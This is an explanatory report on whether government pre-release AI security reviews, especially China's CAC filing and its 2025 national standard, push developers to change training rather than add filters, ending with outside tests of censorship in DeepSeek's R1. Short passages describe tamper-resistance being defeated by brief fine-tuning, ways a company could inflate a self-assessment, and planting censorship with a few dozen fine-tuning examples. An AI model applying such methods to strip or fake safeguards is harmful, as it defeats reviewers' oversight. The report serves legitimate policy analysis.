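# Whether government security assessments before release change how AI models are trained

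## How an expected review could reach back into training

A pre-release assessment is a test or document review that a government, or a body working for one, carries out before an AI model or service reaches the public. China has required one for public chatbots and image generators since 2023. The European Union is phasing in requirements that makers of certain AI systems must meet before selling them. In the United States and Britain, government bodies test some of the most advanced models under voluntary agreements.

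All of these reviews begin after the developer has finished most of the work that gives a model its abilities and habits. A review can influence that work only if the developer expects it and trains the model differently as a result. The developer could instead leave the model unchanged, put a filter around it and choose a convenient launch date.

The difference matters because a filter protects people only while they use the model through the developer's own service, whereas the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) determine its behaviour wherever anyone runs it. It also matters because, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues, a test just before launch cannot catch a model that misbehaves during training or while the company uses it internally.

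### Where a developer can respond

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, describes how developers build a general-purpose AI system in stages. They first collect and clean data, which for a leading model means an immense number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from that data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that has wide knowledge but does not reliably refuse requests of any kind. Later training shapes how the model behaves. It includes safety tuning, which teaches the model what to refuse and how to answer sensitive requests, usually by rewarding some answers and penalising others.

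The developer then builds a product around the model. For example, GPT-5 was one of the models inside ChatGPT, which is a product. The product can include an external filter, which is software that blocks certain inputs or outputs without changing the model's weights. The developer releases the product, then monitors and updates it.

A developer that expects a review can act at any of these points. It can drop material from the data, change what training rewards, or fine-tune the model to refuse more often. These are upstream changes, because they alter the weights. It can also leave the weights alone and add a filter, restrict who gets access, postpone the launch, launch in another country first, or give up on the market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though some attacks get past them. But anyone who downloads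 the weights can run the model without the developer's filter.

The work an upstream change requires depends heavily on when the developer makes it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered weapons-related biology text out of the training data for models they trained from scratch. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 chips, and the classifier that judged the doubtful documents used computing equal to 0.83 percent of that used for training. A developer who decides to filter the data a month after pre-training has to run the pre-training again. Methods for making a finished model "unlearn" a subject exist, but so far they are fragile.

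Safety tuning is much cheaper to redo, and it is the stage a review can most easily affect. Developers already alternate between tuning a model and testing it until the results meet their specification, so they can add a regulator's test to the ones they already run. But the resulting changes may be shallow. In experiments that O'Brien and colleagues cite, a few hundred or fewer steps of further training consistently defeated existing methods for making safeguards tamper-resistant.

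### Who examines what

The best account of how China's filing works in practice is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk under the pseudonym Bit Wise and based on policy documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The company gives the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) test accounts and documents that include its data-labelling rules, blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials, or contractors according to some of the lawyers, then try out the service. The company may fine-tune the model again several times until the CAC is satisfied. The lawyers contradicted one another on details, and practice was changing from quarter to quarter. Still, the account directly describes a review leading to more training, though in reaction to a poor result. A developer anticipating the review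 would have tuned the model before the CAC tested it.

American testers often see a model quite different from the finished service. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and developers frequently gave it models whose safeguards they had reduced or removed. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls the body by its newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and says its staff report informally to the White House. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a classified benchmark for hacking ability and a voluntary scheme under which the government can have a model for up to 30 days before the developer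 releases it to other trusted partners. The order expressly bars using the scheme to create a mandatory licence.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also depends on developers' consent. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in September that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models.

In the EU, makers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, will have to complete a conformity assessment before sale, either themselves or through a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. According to the European Commission, this requirement starts on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys. Separate duties already cover general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and go into many products. The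 Commission also plans to expand Europe's capacity to evaluate models before they reach the market, and expects that capacity to be running by 2027.

Drug regulation is a relevant comparison because companies design their trials knowing that a regulator will judge the results, and researchers have studied this effect for decades.

| Regime | Who tests | What the reviewer examines | Can the reviewer block release? | When developers learn the requirements |
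|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: filing | The provider, then the CAC or its contractors | Finished service and documents | Yes | Published standard, but shifting practice |
| EU: high-risk systems | The maker or a notified body | Documents and finished system | Sale is unlawful without conformity | Law passed in 2024; technical standards late |
| EU: general-purpose models | The developer; the Commission's AI Office may also evaluate | Documents, and the model on demand | No approval step, but the AI Office can order corrections and impose fines | Duties in force since August 2025, with a voluntary code |
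| United States | CAISI; the National Security Agency leads on hacking ability | Often a model with safeguards reduced or removed | No | Hacking benchmark is classified |
| United Kingdom | UK AISI | Models that developers agree to share | No | No legal pass mark |
| Medicines | The company runs trials; the regulator reviews them | Trial results and records | Yes | Guidance and meetings before the main trials |

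### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a developer chooses the response to the review with the lowest c + pF, where c is the cost of the response, p is the chance of failing the review given that response, and F is the cost of failing.

In this invented example, doing nothing costs 0 and fails 50 percent of the time, a filter costs 1 and fails 30 percent of the time, and retuning the model costs 3 and fails 5 percent of the time.

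| Response | Total if failure costs 4 | Total if failure costs 6 | Total if failure costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| Add a filter | 2.2 | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| Retune | 3.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

At 4 the developer does nothing, at 6 it adds a filter, and at 20 it retunes. The exact switching points are 5 and 8. Retuning beats the filter once F exceeds the extra cost of retuning divided by the extra protection it buys:

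F > (c_retune − c_filter) / (p_filter − p_retune) = (3 − 1) / (0.30 − 0.05) = 8

Most of what follows comes from asking what moves that threshold, and which side of it a real regime falls on.

One of the lawyers told Bit Wise that a company in China cannot really fail the filing, since it adjusts the model and tries again. F, the cost of failing, is then the cost of delay, which could be small for a university and ruinous for a start-up whose rivals are already online. F can be above zero even under a voluntary scheme because, as TechTarget pointed out about the American order, businesses with government contracts may have to take part anyway.

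A high F does not guarantee retraining, since the developer can also stay out of the market. Staying out makes sense when failing brings a further penalty, such as a fine or a public finding that the model is dangerous, or when the review is slow and expensive. Otherwise, the developer loses nothing by applying, because failing would only keep it out of the market.

The developer's choice also depends on whether the reviewer tests the raw model. If so, a filter gives no protection, and the chance of failing goes back up to 50 percent. Retuning then has to beat only doing nothing, which it does once F passes 3/0.45, or about 6.7. A developer for whom F is 7 would add a filter for a test of the finished service but retune for a test of the raw model. Access to the raw model makes a far larger difference where filters work well. If a filter cut the chance of failing a test of the finished service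 to 10 percent, F would have to exceed 40 before retuning was worthwhile, and if the filter did as well as retuning, no penalty would be large enough to make the developer retune. Access to training records works in a similar way, because a filter doesn't change what was in the data.

In the United States, if a developer hands over a model with its refusals removed, safety tuning cannot improve the assessment result. The developer would have to change the model's knowledge, either by revising the training data or by trying to make the model unlearn. The form of access that looks deepest therefore pushes developers toward the most expensive response, even though a bad result carries no formal penalty.

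Timing affects both the cost and the benefit of retraining. If the requirement concerns pre-training data and the developer hears of it too late, compliance might cost 30 instead of 3, which would raise the threshold from 8 to 116. If the developer hears in time but only vaguely, it might retune towards the wrong target and still fail 25 percent of the time, which would raise the threshold to 40.

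Regimes differ considerably in how early developers learn the detailed requirements. China's national standard for generative AI services covers training data as well as model behaviour. According to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the authorities issued the standard on 25 April 2025, posted it online on 30 June and brought it into effect on 1 November. The four months between posting and effect are ample for safety tuning but tight for a new pre-training run. In Europe, the law came before the technical detail, and the European Union has blamed late standards and late national assessment frameworks for adding to the burden on companies.

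The American requirements are the hardest for outsiders to see. The administration finalised its testing framework in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* later reported that the administration had refused to hand over key documents after a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the public has no definition of a "covered frontier model" and that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and applies it. Participating companies may know far more, because the White House order lets agencies share assessments with developers and lets developers ask about models still under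 development.

A review is therefore most likely to affect training when failure has serious consequences for the developer, when the reviewer sees the raw model or the training records, and when the developer learns the requirements early enough to act. None of these conditions is necessary. A large enough penalty can make up for a late or shallow review if retraining reduces the chance of failure more than a filter would.

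The model omits the important fact that several companies often share the work. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) analysed a game in which a regulator sets a minimum level of safety, a general-purpose developer builds a model, and a specialist adapts it for sale. They found that a weak rule on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe.

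Suppose, again with invented numbers, that revenue is twice the product's final safety level, the two companies split it evenly, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. With no rule, each adds 0.5 and the product ends at 1.0. If a rule requires the specialist to reach 0.95 and the general-purpose developer adds nothing, the specialist must supply the whole 0.95. This costs it about 0.90 against its 0.95 share of revenue, so it still makes a small profit. The general-purpose developer's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.95, while the product's safety falls from 1.0 to 0.95.

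So a review of finished products could weaken the training that precedes it. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable minimums for both companies avoid this problem and can improve both safety and performance. But their result depends on the greatly simplified assumption that safety is a single number the regulator measures perfectly, so nobody in their game can score well on the test without being safer.

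### Three questions to ask of each case

Developers' own accounts often give little detail about whether training changed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI, the developer of the Grok models, listing safety training and input and output filters as separate safeguards. That is more than many descriptions offer, but the assessors found no further detail on the safety training. Reports of fixes can be just as ambiguous, because a patch could be new training or a new filter. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, relays CAISI's statement that its work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities which the companies later patched. Running downloaded weights without the developer's software gives better evidence, since any refusal that remains must come from the model.

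Whether a review caused a change in training depends on what the developer would have done had it expected no review. If a company would have retuned its model anyway, to please customers or to follow its own policy, the review adds no expense and changes nothing. Similarly, a delay alone doesn't show that a government test was the reason. Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model in November 2026, and Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the purpose as giving researchers time to develop new protections.

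Comparing models from before and after a new rule gives some evidence of its effect, but successive models differ in so many ways that the rule is rarely the only possible explanation for a change. Comparing reviewed models with similar models that face no review gives better evidence. If refusals of some dangerous request rose from 20 to 50 percent among reviewed models and from 20 to 40 percent among unreviewed ones, the review would account for about 10 points of the 30-point rise, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

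In China, researchers could compare products for the public, which go through the demanding filing, with products for businesses, many of which do not. The comparison would be imperfect because the boundary between the two groups is vague. Also, if a company builds both products on the same tuned model, the review affects the business product too, so the comparison would understate the review's effect.

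The cleanest evidence of whether a change did more than help a model pass its review comes from comparing it with a model that is identical except for that change. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters with the same architecture on the same amount of text, some with the biology material filtered out and one without filtering. The filtered models knew less of the targeted material and withstood up to 10,000 steps of training meant to restore it, with no visible loss of unrelated ability. This is strong evidence about the effects of filtering, but not about why companies filter, because the researchers were not preparing for a review.

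Developers rarely train a full second version of a commercial model for comparison, because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. When a developer publishes both a base model and a tuned version, outsiders can at least compare those, preferably with questions that were not in the official test.

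## What China's filing asks of training data and safety tuning

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first let officials test it. The legal basis is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and other departments released on 10 July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August. The Measures require chatbots' answers to represent "core socialist values". Under Article 17, a provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. Geopolitechs noted in *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* that Article 17 left the process and criteria unclear. The CAC has since settled much of the process through practice, and a national standard supplies many of the criteria.

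### From registration to repeated testing

The filing grew out of a much lighter procedure. In March 2022 China began requiring providers of recommendation algorithms, such as those that pick videos for a user's feed, to register within ten working days of starting the service. Bit Wise points out that a deadline after launch suggests a simple register, since a licence would be needed before launch. Rules on "deep synthesis", which covers most AI-generated text, images and sound, repeated the requirement in late 2022, and Article 17 requires generative AI providers to follow the same procedure. The older registration still exists. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law-firm overview from April 2026 (解, 任 and 周, 2026), lists it as a duty for companies that offer deep-synthesis services and for those that supply the technology.

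In practice, companies soon faced more than the text required. Lawyers told Bit Wise in 2024 that a company starts with the ordinary registration, which is largely a formality. If its product is open to the public, it must then complete a separate, much harder procedure that lawyers call the large-model filing. The CAC doesn't use that name, and the lawyers disagreed about whether companies apply for it or wait for the CAC to call them in.

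For the large-model filing, the company tests its own model and submits at least five attachments: a security self-assessment, the service agreement, the rules its data labellers follow, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. These five do not include the training data. The labelling rules and test questions bear directly on safety tuning, because the rules determine which answers labellers mark as acceptable and the questions show where the model still goes wrong, while the keyword list is used for filtering.

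Officials then test the model and the developer fine-tunes it further, in rounds that continue until the CAC is satisfied. The CAC does not publish what it asks. All the insiders Bit Wise spoke to expected the tests to focus on content control, but they gave conflicting accounts of whether provincial offices run the tests or only forward the documents to the central CAC.

Scholars disagree about whether this system amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies now only register their security assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence before launch. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators came to treat registration as a licence, because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. Zhang's description fits the wording of the law and the ordinary registration. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's description for public chatbots, since officials get access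 before launch and can keep a service offline. The difference matters for training because a company that only has to send in a form has little reason to retune its model.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest count, in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), is 1,245 filed services as of 31 October 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the total at 748 at the end of 2025, so the CAC accepted 497 in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was already struggling to keep up and was considering a lighter track for less risky models. It is unclear whether officials still test every service as closely as the lawyers described. The CAC has published only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate.

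A further 955 applications have gone through a simpler local registration because they run on a model that has already completed the filing. One company's safety tuning can therefore carry over into many products whose makers never face the full review. China places the heavier duty on the company whose model the others build on, whereas the perverse result in the game that Laufer and colleagues analysed came from regulating only the specialist at the end of the chain.

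Launching without a filing has become riskier. Applications must display the name and filing or registration number of the model they use, and Huawei's app store has added a check for it. According to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, the CAC found in Shanghai that several generative AI platforms had skipped mandatory security assessments, and some had to suspend services pending review.

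### What the standard requires of the data

The 2025 national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is the most detailed public statement of what a company must do. Its introduction lists filing and registration among the work it is meant to support. The standard defines 31 types of risk. Eight concern "core socialist values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harm to the national image. Nine concern discrimination, and the other 14 cover commercial violations, people's individual rights, and accuracy and reliability in sensitive fields such as medicine. A February 2024 predecessor also advised developers to watch for deception, self-replication and help with making biological or chemical weapons, but the drafters had removed that passage by May 2024. Any pressure the standard puts on training therefore mostly concerns content.

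That pressure begins before the company collects any data. Under clause 4.1.1 it must sample each proposed source, such as a website, a data vendor or an open dataset. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning it contains any of 29 of the 31 risks, the company may not collect from that source. It must sample again after collection and drop the source if the share exceeds 5 percent.

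The 5 percent rule is strict because it applies to whole sources. Suppose an online forum has a million posts, of which 60,000 contain forbidden material. Filtering out those posts would leave 940,000 that a company could use, but the rule excludes the entire forum. This makes it the part of the standard most likely to change what a model knows, rather than how it answers.

The company must also filter everything it keeps. Clause 4.2.1 covers all training data, which the standard defines to include both pre-training data and the data for later tuning. An appendix sets out two checks of the result. People must examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each kind of data, such as text or images, and find at least 96 percent acceptable. Software must check at least 10 percent of the data and find at least 98 percent acceptable. The source rule alone would not ensure this, because if every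 source contained exactly 5 percent forbidden material, the combined data would be 95 percent acceptable and would fail both checks.

Clause 4.1.2 is much looser. A company that needs foreign data, which includes material from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. CSET's translation gives no ratio in either the clause or the method for checking it. A developer that trains mostly on English text could argue that its mixture is reasonable, and an assessor would probably struggle to prove otherwise.

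The rules on labelled examples come closest to safety tuning. Companies must write separate labelling rules for examples that teach a model to do a task and examples that make its answers safer. They need only spot-check the task examples, but a reviewer must approve every safety example. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, reports that a draft companion standard would have required safety examples to make up at least 30 percent of all labelled examples. If the final version kept this minimum, it would directly control part of what goes into the tuning data.

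It may have survived, but outsiders can't easily tell. China finalised that companion standard in April 2025, along with another on pre-training and fine-tuning data. When CSET published its translations of the drafts, it had not found a public full text of either final standard. The draft on training data was meant for companies to use in evaluating themselves, and regulators could also use it as a reference. Foreign researchers may therefore not have read some of China's most detailed rules on training.

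### Why a filter does not count on paper

Under clause 5.1, a company must use the safety of "model-generated content" as one of its primary indicators when judging results during training. The clause suggests that the company build a bank of questions likely to draw out risky answers, optimise the model with it and test again, or fine-tune the model on labelled safety examples. The company may use other techniques, but an assessor who follows the appendix will look in the training records for evidence that it carried out some safety optimisation and measured the effect.

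Clause 5.2 then sets the pass mark. At least 90 percent of the model-generated content must be free of all 31 risks.

These requirements are strict mainly because of a short note to clause 5.1, which defines model-generated content as what the model directly outputs, before any other processing. A forbidden answer therefore counts as a failure even if a filter deletes it before the user sees it. In principle, a company whose model falls short of 90 percent must change the model itself.

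The standard also requires filters. A company must use keywords, classifiers or similar tools to detect forbidden requests, and must suspend service to users who persist. It must do this as well as tune the model, so filtering cannot replace tuning. If the company finds a safety problem after launch, clause 5.3 also calls for targeted fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for better answers.

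The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample that it should answer. For this test, the appendix refers to the model's "refusal behavior" and does not repeat the phrase about model-generated content, so a company might argue that refusals by its filter count. That would be a strained reading of a section headed "Model Output Safety", but the text doesn't quite exclude it.

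The questions a model must answer include ones about China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs. This makes safety tuning harder to avoid, because a company that filters out every political question will fail the limit on refusals. It needs a model that can discuss these subjects in terms the authorities accept, which generally means training it to do so.

### A worked example

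The following invented company tests three versions of its model. The pass marks and sample sizes are the minimum ones in the appendix.

| Test | Pass mark | First version | After one retuning | After a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers out of 1,000, judged by people | At least 900 | 870 | 940 | 925 |
| Acceptable answers out of 1,000, judged by software | At least 900 | 905 | 955 | 940 |
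| Refusals out of 300 questions it should refuse | At least 285 | 262 | 294 | 288 |
| Refusals out of 300 questions it should answer | At most 15 | 6 | 27 | 12 |
| Result | All must pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The first version gives too many forbidden answers. The company tunes it to be more cautious, but it then refuses 9 percent of the questions it should answer. A second round of tuning, with more examples of acceptable answers, brings all four results within the limits.

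Suppose the company had left the first version unchanged and added a filter that caught 100 of its 130 forbidden answers. Users would see 30 such answers in every 1,000, so the service would look 97 percent acceptable, but the official score would still be 87 percent.

A developer who wants to pass at the first attempt has to tune beyond the published figure, because the test questions are sampled at random. If a model refuses 95 percent of a large bank of questions it should refuse, it will refuse fewer than the required 285 in a random sample of 300 about 43 percent of the time. If it refuses 97 percent, the chance of failing drops to about 2 percent.

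NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, gives the same advice for a different reason. It recommends a refusal rate of at least 97 percent and a bank of 5,000 to 10,000 questions (the standard requires 2,000) because provincial CAC offices often demand more than the published minimum. NetEase has a commercial interest in making compliance sound difficult, but its claim is specific and fits the lawyers' accounts of officials who keep asking for changes. If it is right, developers tune their models to what they think their provincial office will want, and the published thresholds understate the pressure on them.

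### Who checks the results

Few companies have their models tested independently, which weakens what would otherwise be strong pressure to change how they train them. Companies run the tests themselves or hire an agency of their choice, and industry insiders said that almost none had hired one. The standard is also not legally binding in itself, since the "T" in GB/T marks it as recommended.

A company also writes its own test questions, so it can influence whether its model reaches the 90 percent pass mark. The standard requires at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14. Those minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and the company can choose the subjects of the other 870. A model might answer 80 percent of the political and discrimination questions acceptably and 99 percent of the rest. Its expected score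 would be 91 percent, a pass, if the company chose the easier subjects for all 870 questions, but 83 percent, a fail, if it chose the harder ones.

The company must submit the question set with its filing, so officials can at least see whether it is lopsided. The company may also have tuned the model on those questions, in which case a good score could partly reflect familiarity with them. The CAC asks its own questions, which is the main protection against both problems.

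The CAC asks its test questions through test accounts, which give access to the finished service with its filter on. A developer in China therefore grades the raw model itself, while the CAC grades the finished service, where a filter can help. An honest developer has to retune a model that falls short, but one willing to inflate its self-assessment might be able to rely largely on a good filter.

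Some evidence suggests that filters alone often fail to satisfy the CAC. Bit Wise's interviewees described repeated fine-tuning, which would make little sense if a longer keyword list were enough. But the interviewees were lawyers and may not have distinguished carefully between changes to the model and changes to the software around it.

The data rules are even harder to enforce, because questioning a chatbot cannot reveal whether 4 or 6 percent of a website's content was forbidden material. Several lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data and respecting intellectual property are difficult to enforce. L-Squared, an anonymous technology worker in Beijing, argued that companies can use non-compliant data and conceal it. In the introduction to its translation, CSET also questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models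 in China.

So companies can most easily ignore the parts of the standard that cover the earliest stages of training. The safety-tuning requirements are harder to ignore, because a poorly tuned model is likely to do badly in the CAC's own tests. If the filing changes how Chinese models are trained, it probably changes the tuning more than the pre-training.

The forerunner of the standard required companies to build public services only on foundation models that had completed the filing. Some readers took this as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama 3. Some Chinese lawyers thought a company could still pass with one if it fine-tuned the model enough to demonstrate compliance. On that reading, a company could pass with a model whose pre-training had followed none of China's data rules. The May 2024 draft dropped the clause.

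### What companies say they have done

Alibaba has argued openly for lighter control of training data. In an April 2024 article, it proposed three red lines: national security, personal information and trade secrets. Beyond those, it wanted regulators to avoid excessive control of what goes into a model and to put more of the restrictions on what comes out. Lin (2025) made a similar proposal in *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究*, published in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and listed regulatory policy among the constraints on the supply of training data.

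Alibaba's request is modest evidence that the data rules have some effect, because a company that could safely ignore them would have less reason to ask for a change. It isn't evidence that Alibaba had removed any particular data, and companies also lobby against rules they expect to become expensive. If granted, the request would shift the burden from training data to tuning and filters.

Alibaba also described its safety work in a white paper published in February 2024. The company attributed much of the risk to malicious users and called control of users one of the most effective measures, which is an argument for filtering requests. The paper covers content controls from the training data to the running service, in an order that Bit Wise found very similar to the standard's. This similarity is difficult to interpret because Alibaba's cloud company helped write the standard, as did DeepSeek,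 Baidu, Huawei's cloud company, MiniMax, universities and state bodies. Alibaba may have changed its practice to match the requirements, or the drafters may have written existing practice into them.

Helping to write a standard also gives a company early warning. Even outsiders had more warning of the 5 percent rule than the four months between the standard's online publication and its entry into force, because a public draft of the standard's predecessor included the rule in October 2023. A developer planning a pre-training run in 2025 therefore had ample time to take it into account.

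Developers' technical reports offer limited evidence of whether the filing changes training. In *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) cite Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5, which describes using harmlessness and debiasing criteria in later training. These criteria do affect training, but developers everywhere tune for harmlessness, and Alibaba could have used them to serve customers as easily as to satisfy the CAC. Cui and colleagues also found that 5 of the 11 foreign models they tested met their compliance threshold, including Claude and GPT models, which are not offered in mainland China. A fair amount of the tuning that the standard calls for would therefore evidently happen without it. The filing is a more plausible cause of tuning on China's political system and history, which foreign developers have no comparable reason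 to do.

### What changed during the enforcement campaigns

The CAC also runs periodic campaigns against services that are already online. These make it riskier for companies to skip the pre-release assessment, and the CAC's reports on the campaigns give examples of what companies changed.

In April 2025 the CAC began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. Its first phase was to strengthen control of AI technology at the source, as Wininger explains in *China Launches Special Campaign*. Jiang (2025) reports in *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* that the authorities had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products by June. The company actions Jiang describes, intercepting and deleting content, would not require new training. Platforms in Zhejiang province, for example, blocked or removed more than 25.5 million items and queries.

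The 2026 campaign targeted training data more directly. Its first phase covered unfiled models, weak review and filtering, and unsafe training data. The CAC's report on that phase, published by Xinhua as *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), lists five companies and what each did.

| Company | Reported change | Where the change was made |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Checks for filings and AI-content labels in its app store | Distribution |
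| Alibaba | Better matching of digital fingerprints and blocked keywords | Filter |
| Zhipu | A review model that cross-checks difficult cases, such as conversations whose intent reverses midway | Filter |
| MiniMax | Detection and blocking of attempts to write viruses or phishing software | Probably a filter |
| DeepSeek | Detection of anomalies while collecting and preparing data | Training data |

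Only DeepSeek's change clearly took place upstream. Its stated purpose was to prevent data poisoning, in which attackers use malicious samples to covertly manipulate a model. DeepSeek has its own reasons to prevent such attacks, so the campaign may have sped up the work or merely given the company an occasion to report it. The CAC's report doesn't indicate how much data the new checks removed.

The authorities in Zhejiang, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, organised corrections covering the safety of training data and models' ability to review content. The report's examples are better judgement of meaning and frequent repeat testing, which could involve either the model or its filter. Nationally, the CAC had nine open datasets taken down. Developers who would have used those datasets now have to find other data, regardless of how they view the filing.

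In the second phase the CAC turned to harmful content. 羊城派, a Guangzhou news service, reports in *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026) that the CAC pressed the makers of four leading assistants, Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie, to examine their services and get better at catching content harmful to minors. These companies and several social media platforms responded with improved recognition models, real-time warnings, labels on AI-generated material and continually updated banks of risky questions. The companies could have used the question banks for new tuning, but the other measures work outside the model.

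The agency behind these reports has an interest in showing that its campaigns work, and the companies had an interest in sounding cooperative. Even so, most of the changes they publicised were filters. A company under pressure to fix a live service quickly would naturally start with filters, whatever clause 5.3 says about fine-tuning. Developers preparing a new model for its filing have more time, so they may choose differently.

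### New kinds of service in 2026

During 2026 the CAC began announcing filings for generative AI that runs on phones. Seven services completed the process in July and August, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and three more in September and October. The standard requires them to carry a keyword filter on the device and to update it whenever the phone is online. The model's own training matters more for these services because a company has less control over a filter on somebody's phone than over one on its own servers, and a phone that stays offline will keep using an old keyword list.

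The CAC has also included training requirements in its rules for AI that imitates human companionship. A December 2025 draft, in the translation by GMT8 Press, calls for training data that fits core socialist values and embodies traditional Chinese culture. It also lists methods for making answers safer, including adversarial training, which exposes a model to hostile prompts so it learns to resist them. The final measures came into force in July 2026, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), and one such service completed its filing in September or October.

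## What tests of Chinese models show

China's rules call for changes to training, but most of the changes companies have publicised are filters. Outside researchers have questioned the models to try to find out what developers did. Their tests leave little doubt that Chinese models are unusually restricted on Chinese politics, and that at least one developer trained such restrictions into a model's weights. It is much harder to establish whether the filing was the reason, because Chinese chatbots are also subject to a censorship system that long predates it.

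### Inside the model or around it

The clearest case is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so people can run it privately. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that the model still withholds answers on Chinese politics when they do.

The researchers chose 96 sensitive topics with the help of an archive of articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. They gathered questions on these topics from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, then removed any that at least one of three American models treated as harmful, since R1 might refuse those for ordinary safety reasons. This filtering was necessary because OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83 percent of an existing public set of questions about the Chinese Communist Party, many of which would be unsafe in any country.

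Of the remaining questions, the researchers kept only the roughly 10,030 that R1 censored. R1's censorship rate on this set is 100 percent by design, so it doesn't show how often R1 censors in general. A second set, with 30 new questions on each of the 96 topics, gives a better idea. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of those topics.

R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the censored responses it left the reasoning blank, and in 97 percent of them it then gave a stock statement favourable to China. For example, when asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan had always been part of China. No company filter was involved, so this behaviour must come from training.

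DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3, its general-purpose model from December 2024, yet V3 censored only about 13 percent of the 10,030 questions. Some of that gap arises because the researchers had picked the questions based on R1's responses to them. But the gap is large enough to suggest that most of R1's censorship came from training after the shared pre-training. The two models came out weeks apart under the same national rules, so the rules alone did not determine how heavily DeepSeek restricted each one.

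DeepSeek also released six smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples derived from R1. The smaller models censored between 0.15 and 0.30 percent of the questions, so R1's restrictions barely carried over. Naseh and colleagues think a few censored answers may have slipped into the examples. It is unclear whether DeepSeek deliberately left political tuning out of these models.

Adding the censorship would have taken little work. Naseh and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Alibaba model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and did about as well on mathematics and science tests as one trained without the 30 answers. When the researchers used the same refusal sentence in every censored example, ten examples were enough to produce a censorship rate of 98.5 percent.

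However, the tuning had side effects. The more censored examples the researchers added, the more often the model censored other sensitive topics and skipped its reasoning on unrelated science questions. Checking for such damage may therefore be the main expense for a developer who tunes a model on a narrow topic to prepare for a review.

Chinese companies also block material outside the model. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues put 80 sensitive questions to five chatbots in March 2025. They asked each question in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, making 240 versions, and repeated each version five times. They recorded the data passing between their browser and each service, so they could recognise a block even when it looked like an ordinary refusal on screen. Baidu's chatbot blocked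 186 of the 240 versions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14.

These counts leave out refusals that the model itself wrote. A service could have a low count because its model already avoids the subject, so Doubao's count of 14 does not show that it is the most open of the five.

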